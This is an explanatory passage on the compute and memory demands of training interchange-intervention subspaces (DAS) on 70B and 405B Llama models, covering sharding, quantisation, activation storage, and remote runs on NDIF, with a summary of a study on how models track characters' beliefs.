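An A100 has at most 80 GB of memory. At 2 bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion parameters takes 140 GB and one with 405 billion takes 810 GB. A trained subspace is tiny by comparison, as the figures for two of Meta's Llama models show:

| | Llama-3-70B | Llama-3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 80 | 126 |
| Hidden dimension d | 8,192 | 16,384 |
| Weights in 16 bits | 140 GB | 810 GB |
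| Weights in 8 bits | 70 GB | 405 GB |
| Weights in 4 bits | 35 GB | 203 GB |
| U with k = 64, in 32 bits | 2.1 MB | 4.2 MB |
| Full rotation, in 32 bits | 0.27 GB | 1.1 GB |

Even a full rotation matrix would add little to memory use. For the 405B model, the matrix, its gradient, Adam's averages and PyTorch's extra copies would take about 10 GB, just over 1% of what the weights take, so any large reduction in memory has to come from the frozen model.

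The size of a frozen model also affects whether researchers study it. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues looked up the largest model in each of 184 interpretability papers. In 2019–2020, the median openly released model was 2.7 times as large as the median model in these papers, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider models of up to 70 billion parameters feasible for laboratories with 80 GB GPUs. For larger models, researchers need several machines and have to fit their experiment into the code that coordinates those machines.

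### Splitting the model by layers

Sharding splits a model's weights over several GPUs. The simplest way is to assign whole layers to each. Suppose one A100 holds layers 0 to 39 of Llama-3-70B and another holds layers 40 to 79, and a researcher trains a subspace at the output of layer 20. U has to be on the first GPU, because PyTorch multiplies two matrices only if they are on the same device. With 16 pairs of 80-token prompts, a training step goes like this:

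1. The first GPU runs the source prompts up to layer 20 and saves one vector per prompt.
2. It runs the base prompts up to layer 20, makes the swap and continues to layer 39.
3. The residual stream of all tokens crosses to the second GPU. This is 16 × 80 × 8,192 numbers, or 21 MB in 16 bits.
4. The second GPU runs layers 40 to 79 and computes the loss.
5. The gradient travels back through layers 79 to 40, crosses to the first GPU as another 21 MB, and continues through layers 39 to 21 to U.

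U, its gradient and Adam's averages all stay on the first GPU. If the swap is instead at layer 60, U belongs on the second GPU. The forward pass still sends activations from the source and base runs to the second GPU, but no gradient has to return to the first, which doesn't need to save any activations for the backward pass.

Each transfer takes about a millisecond, compared with roughly a second for the model's computation. Waiting takes more time than the transfers, because each GPU is idle while the other works. Splitting the batch into smaller parts reduces the waiting, since the first GPU can start on the next part while the second is still processing the previous one.

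A 70B model needs ten times as much computation per token as Alpaca. A run of 60,000 pairs, which took 1.5 hours in the Alpaca study, would therefore take about 15 hours on two A100s working in turn. At the same speed, a run of 400 pairs, the number used in the multilingual syntax study, would take six minutes.

The weights leave 10 GB free on each GPU. By the same estimate as for Alpaca, every layer above the swap has to keep about 0.25 MB per token for the backward pass. With a batch of 16, the 40 layers on the second GPU would need 13 GB, which would not fit, but a batch of eight would.

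A hook that works on one GPU can fail once the researcher splits the model across several. If U is on the first GPU and the hook runs at a layer 60 stored on another, PyTorch raises a device-mismatch error. The same error occurs if the source activation comes from a layer on another GPU, or if the correct answers are on the wrong GPU for the loss computation. To fix the error for U, the researcher can create U on the GPU that holds its layer or move it inside the hook with `U.to(h.device)`, which copies 2 MB at rank 64 and sends the gradient back to the original. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues similarly move the trained matrix to the activation's device in sample code for a linear probe on Llama-3.1-405B.

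*[P2] Multi-GPU model sharding with intervening evaluation and training* (2024), an entry in pyvene's public issue list, reports that nobody had tested the library on several GPUs as of that January. The code assumed that the model fits on one GPU, which is not the case for 70B models, according to the issue. The issue says each trained intervention would have to be on the same machine as the component it modifies, and proposes testing untrained swaps first.

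The issue had no visible replies by November 2025, but a later version of the library could have fixed the problem without a note there. A researcher can check by splitting a small model across two GPUs and comparing the loss and the gradient of U with those from a single GPU.

### Quantised frozen models

Quantisation is the other way to fit a large model into memory. At 4 bits per weight, Llama-3-70B takes 35 GB, plus a few gigabytes for scale factors and parts that usually stay in 16 bits. It then fits on one A100 with about 40 GB to spare. At 8 bits it would also fit, but with less than 10 GB left for activations.

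Stanford NLP's *pyreft by pyvene* shows how to load a 4-bit model for LoReFT. The weights are in a format called NF4, and the computation uses bfloat16. The forward pass goes through two steps at each weight matrix:

1. The program converts the stored 4-bit numbers back to 16-bit numbers, which gives a matrix W close to the original.
2. It multiplies the activation x by W.

The backward pass converts the weights again and multiplies the incoming gradient by Wᵀ. Rounding has no useful derivative, because a small change to a weight usually leaves its rounded value unchanged. This would be a problem for training the weights, but here they are constants. U therefore gets the correct gradient for the quantised model, apart from the usual rounding in 16-bit arithmetic. U can stay in 32 bits.

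The gradient computed through quantized weights differs from the original model's gradient. Suppose that an output of the original model is 0.62x₁ − 0.40x₂ and that the stored weights round to 0.5 and −0.5. The activation then receives the gradient (0.5, −0.5) instead of (0.62, −0.40), which is 12 degrees off. A rank-1 intervention that learned the quantized model's direction would capture most, but not all, of the effect in the original model. This example rounds more coarsely than NF4, whose errors are roughly a tenth of a typical weight, but in a real model the errors also accumulate over dozens of layers.

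A subspace trained on a quantised model is evidence about that model. To test whether it also works in the original 16-bit model, a researcher can load U into that model and measure IIA on the same test pairs. This takes a few hundred forward passes and no backward pass, so a borrowed or rented machine is enough. If IIA falls, a few more training steps in 16 bits would show whether U only needed a small correction.

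### Recomputing and storing activations

Activation recomputation, also called gradient checkpointing, saves only the vectors that enter each layer. When the backward pass reaches a layer, the program runs the layer again to recover the values it discarded. For a swap at layer 0 of Llama-3-70B, with 16 prompts of 80 tokens, this reduces the saved activations from about 26 GB to 2 GB.

Recomputing activations instead of storing them saves memory but requires a second forward pass through all the layers above the swap. This adds about 50% to the computation for a swap at the first layer and 25% for one in the middle. Smaller batches also save memory, without recomputation, so they are the better first choice unless a single long prompt already fills the GPU.

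Recomputation can also interfere with hooks. If the intervention is inside a recomputed layer, its hook runs again during the backward pass and must make exactly the same change as in the forward pass. pyvene's hooks track time steps, so they could count the second call as a new step. Comparing the gradient of U with and without recomputation on a small model would reveal this error.

Storing activations saves computation instead, as it does for Alpaca. A source vector of Llama-3-70B takes 16 KB, so storing one for each of 20,000 pairs takes only 0.3 GB per layer.

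The base activations, which the program has to store for all 80 tokens of each prompt, take 26 GB for each layer, or about 2 TB for all 80 layers. In return, the program can remove the layers below the swap from the GPU. Each layer of Llama-3-70B takes about 1.7 GB in 16 bits, and the output matrix takes another 2 GB:

| Swap at the output of | Layers still needed | Weights on the GPU |
|---|---|---|
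| Layer 20 | 59 | 103 GB |
| Layer 40 | 39 | 69 GB |
| Layer 60 | 19 | 35 GB |

A single A100 could therefore train a subspace anywhere in the upper half of a 70B model without quantisation. The program would first have to run all the prompts through the lower layers once to collect the activations. It could do this by loading a few layers at a time from ordinary memory. The same approach would cover only about the top ten layers of Llama-3.1-405B, because each layer takes 6.4 GB of the A100's memory.

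Stored activations are valid only for the model that produced them. A researcher who collects them from a 16-bit model and then trains the intervention with 4-bit upper layers is studying a mixture of two models. The training pairs also have to stay fixed, or at least use only prompts whose activations were stored.

### Running an intervention on a shared model

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) avoids the memory problem for the individual researcher by keeping large models loaded on shared GPUs. NNsight, the library in which researchers write interventions as ordinary PyTorch code, can send an experiment to this service. A low-rank swap at layer 40 might look like this:

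```python
with llama.trace([source, base], remote=True):
    h = llama.model.layers[40].output[0]
    diff = h[0, i] - h[1, j]
    h[1, j] = h[1, j] + U @ (U.T @ diff)
    logits = llama.lm_head.output[1, -1].save()
```

The source and the base are two rows of one batch, and i and j are the token positions. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues use the same arrangement to copy a whole vector from a prompt about the Colosseum into one about the Louvre, which changes the predicted city from Paris to Rome.

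The code runs in several stages:

1. The researcher's computer loads only the model's structure, without its weights. NNsight can check the shapes of the tensors in advance.
2. NNsight sends the graph of the researcher's commands to NDIF.
3. NDIF passes it to every GPU that holds a part of the model. For the largest models, each GPU holds a slice of every weight matrix instead of whole layers. If the intervention uses an activation that is spread over several GPUs, NDIF first assembles the complete tensor, applies the researcher's commands and divides the result again.
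4. NDIF returns only the values marked with `save()`, here one list of logits, the scores from which the model computes its next-token probabilities.

Assembling the tensor matters for a subspace intervention, because Uᵀh needs all the entries of h.

#### Training through the service

NNsight supports gradients as well as trained parameters. A researcher can call `backward()` inside the block and read or change the gradient at any module. Training can use a "session", which combines many forward and backward passes into a single request. The trainable matrices and the optimizer are created on the server, and only the final result has to be sent back.

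Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give two examples of such code but report no results for either. One trains a rank-4 LoRA adapter on the last MLP of Llama-3.1-70B so that the model answers "Paris" to a blank prompt. The other trains the linear probe on Llama-3.1-405B. The probe is 4,096 wide, a quarter of that model's hidden dimension, so this example could not run as printed. The examples illustrate how remote training should work, but they are not evidence that anyone has trained a useful intervention on a model of this size.

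DAS would also need an orthogonal parametrisation. NDIF accepts only approved operations, to keep users from interfering with each other, so a researcher would have to check whether these include the functions that PyTorch's standard orthogonal parametrisation uses. At rank 1 this check hardly matters, because dividing a vector by its length is enough.

#### Measured overheads

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also ran their timing test for swaps through NDIF. All times are in seconds:

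| | Own machine | NDIF |
|---|---|---|
| Swap, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Swap, Llama-3.1-70B | 1.99 | 2.37 |
| Loading, Llama-3.1-8B | 6.0 | 0.5 |
| Loading, Llama-3.1-70B | 43.6 | 0.7 |

Sending the request adds 0.4 to 0.7 seconds, which is a large part of the total for the small model and about a fifth for the large one. At 0.4 seconds per request, sending each of the 3,760 batches in an Alpaca-sized run separately would add 25 minutes. Using a session avoids nearly all of this overhead.

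Waiting for other users may cause longer delays. When Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues described NDIF, it ran requests for the same model one at a time, though they planned to batch them later. Without batching, a training session of several hours would block everyone else using that model, so short runs suit the service much better.

Petals, an earlier system for sharing large models, spreads a model's layers across volunteers' computers. A researcher who wants to modify an activation has to download it, change it and send it back. In a test over a connection of about 60 MB per second, NDIF was much faster at interventions, although the two systems had similar speeds at ordinary text processing.

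#### Models and access

According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, NDIF uses H200 and A40 GPUs at the University of Illinois. Its computing resources are free for researchers and students with a US affiliation or collaborator, while the software is available worldwide. An H200 has 141 GB of memory, so a machine with eight of them can hold Llama-3.1-405B at 16-bit precision.

In April 2026, NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* listed Llama-3.1-405B, gpt-oss-20B, GPT-J-6B and the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell. NDIF says it also hosts other sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 models. Researchers can request more models, including checkpoints from partway through training. NDIF (2025) announced a pilot for these requests in autumn 2025.

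Wu's pyvene tutorial has a section on running the library on NDIF, so in principle a researcher could develop a configuration on a small model and then use it on a hosted one. Before training this way, it would be sensible to check on the small model that `backward()` produces a gradient for U.

### Tracking beliefs in models with 70 and 405 billion parameters

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira et al., 2025) studies how language models track what the characters in a story believe. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model is then asked what one of them believes a container holds, and the right answer is "unknown" if that character cannot know.

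Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered 95% of these questions correctly, and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct answered 88%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 72% correctly, but only 31% when the story also specified who could observe whom. However, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored above 90% on both versions, so the task does not require a model too large for one GPU.

The hypothesised algorithm labels each character, object and drink as "first" or "second". At the end of the prompt, the model uses the labels of the character and the object to find the label of the right drink. It then uses this label to look up the drink. Prakash and colleagues call each of these steps a lookback.

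Interchange interventions can distinguish the label from the drink. Suppose the answer to the base prompt is "coffee", the second drink in its story, and the answer to the source prompt is "tea", the first drink in a story with different drinks. Swapping the label at the last token should make the model answer "beer", the first drink in the base story and the answer to neither prompt. Swapping the drink itself should produce "tea". In the 70B model, swaps at layers 34 to 52 consistently produced "beer", and swaps after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 test pairs.

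#### A subspace selected from a fixed basis

Prakash and colleagues also looked for the subspace that carries each variable in the 70B model, in 16-bit precision. They trained a mask over a fixed basis, much like the PCA masks in the MIB benchmark, instead of using DAS. The basis was the singular vectors of 500 activations at one layer and token, i.e. the perpendicular directions that best account for those activations. The loss also penalised the number of selected directions.

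Training used 80 pairs in batches of four for one epoch, or 20 updates. The mask can choose among at most 500 directions, whereas DAS at rank 64 would train 524,288 parameters. As in MIB, a mask by itself saves little computation, so most of the saving comes from using few pairs.

For both the label and the drink, swapping only the selected directions had the same effect as swapping the whole vector. Prakash and colleagues also compared the subspaces with the model's weights. They measured how strongly each attention head reads from the subspace that carries the label, and found the strongest alignment in later layers, where the algorithm predicts that the lookup happens. This check needs no further runs of the model, and its result makes it less likely that the selected directions affect the output only through a route the model does not normally use.

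On BigToM, another set of stories about beliefs, the label again appeared at the last token at almost the same layers, but the directions of the subspaces differed considerably. The model may represent the label differently in different kinds of text. However, the singular vectors depend on the activations used to compute them, so part of the difference could come from the choice of basis. Swapping the subspace from one dataset on prompts from the other would test this more directly than comparing the directions.

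#### Whole-vector swaps at 405 billion parameters

Prakash and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-405B on NDIF with 8-bit weights. They swapped whole residual-stream vectors on 80 pairs per experiment and found the same pattern as in the 70B model. They skipped the subspace experiments, citing "computational constraints".

Even without a trained subspace, the swaps show at which layers the last token carries the label, though not which directions carry it. This is because copying the whole vector cannot produce "beer" just by transferring the source's answer, which is "tea". The swaps are also evidence that 8-bit quantisation leaves this mechanism intact, but the evidence is weak because nobody ran the same model in 16 bits for comparison.

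Prakash and colleagues also skipped the subspace experiments for the 14B Qwen model, whose weights take only 28 GB at 16-bit precision, so memory was probably not the only obstacle. The number of layers, tokens and variables to test may have mattered as much as model size.

#### The largest model with a trained DAS subspace

The studies at this scale obtained their subspaces in different ways:

| Model | Study | Swapped activations | Origin of the subspace |
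|---|---|---|---|
| Two models of 70B or more, the larger with 72B | *The Geometry of Metaphor* | Rank-32 subspace | Trained with DAS |
| Llama-3-70B | Prakash and colleagues | Whole vectors and subspaces | Selected from singular vectors with a trained mask |
| Llama-3.1-405B | Prakash and colleagues | Whole vectors | None |

The largest model with a trained DAS subspace appears to have 72 billion parameters, though less visible work may have used a larger one. The 72B model's weights take up 144 GB at 16-bit precision, so training on A100s would have required sharding, quantisation or storing part of the model outside GPU memory.

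A short DAS run on Llama-3.1-405B would need only a modest amount of computation. The model needs about 58 times as much computation per token as Alpaca. At the speed of the Alpaca study, one A100 would process 400 pairs of 80-token prompts in about 35 minutes if the model fitted into its memory. Repeating the run for all 126 layers at one token position would take 73 hours, about ten times as long as whole-vector swaps on 80 pairs per layer. Using whole-vector swaps to choose the layers first, as *The Geometry of Metaphor* did, would avoid most of those 73 hours.
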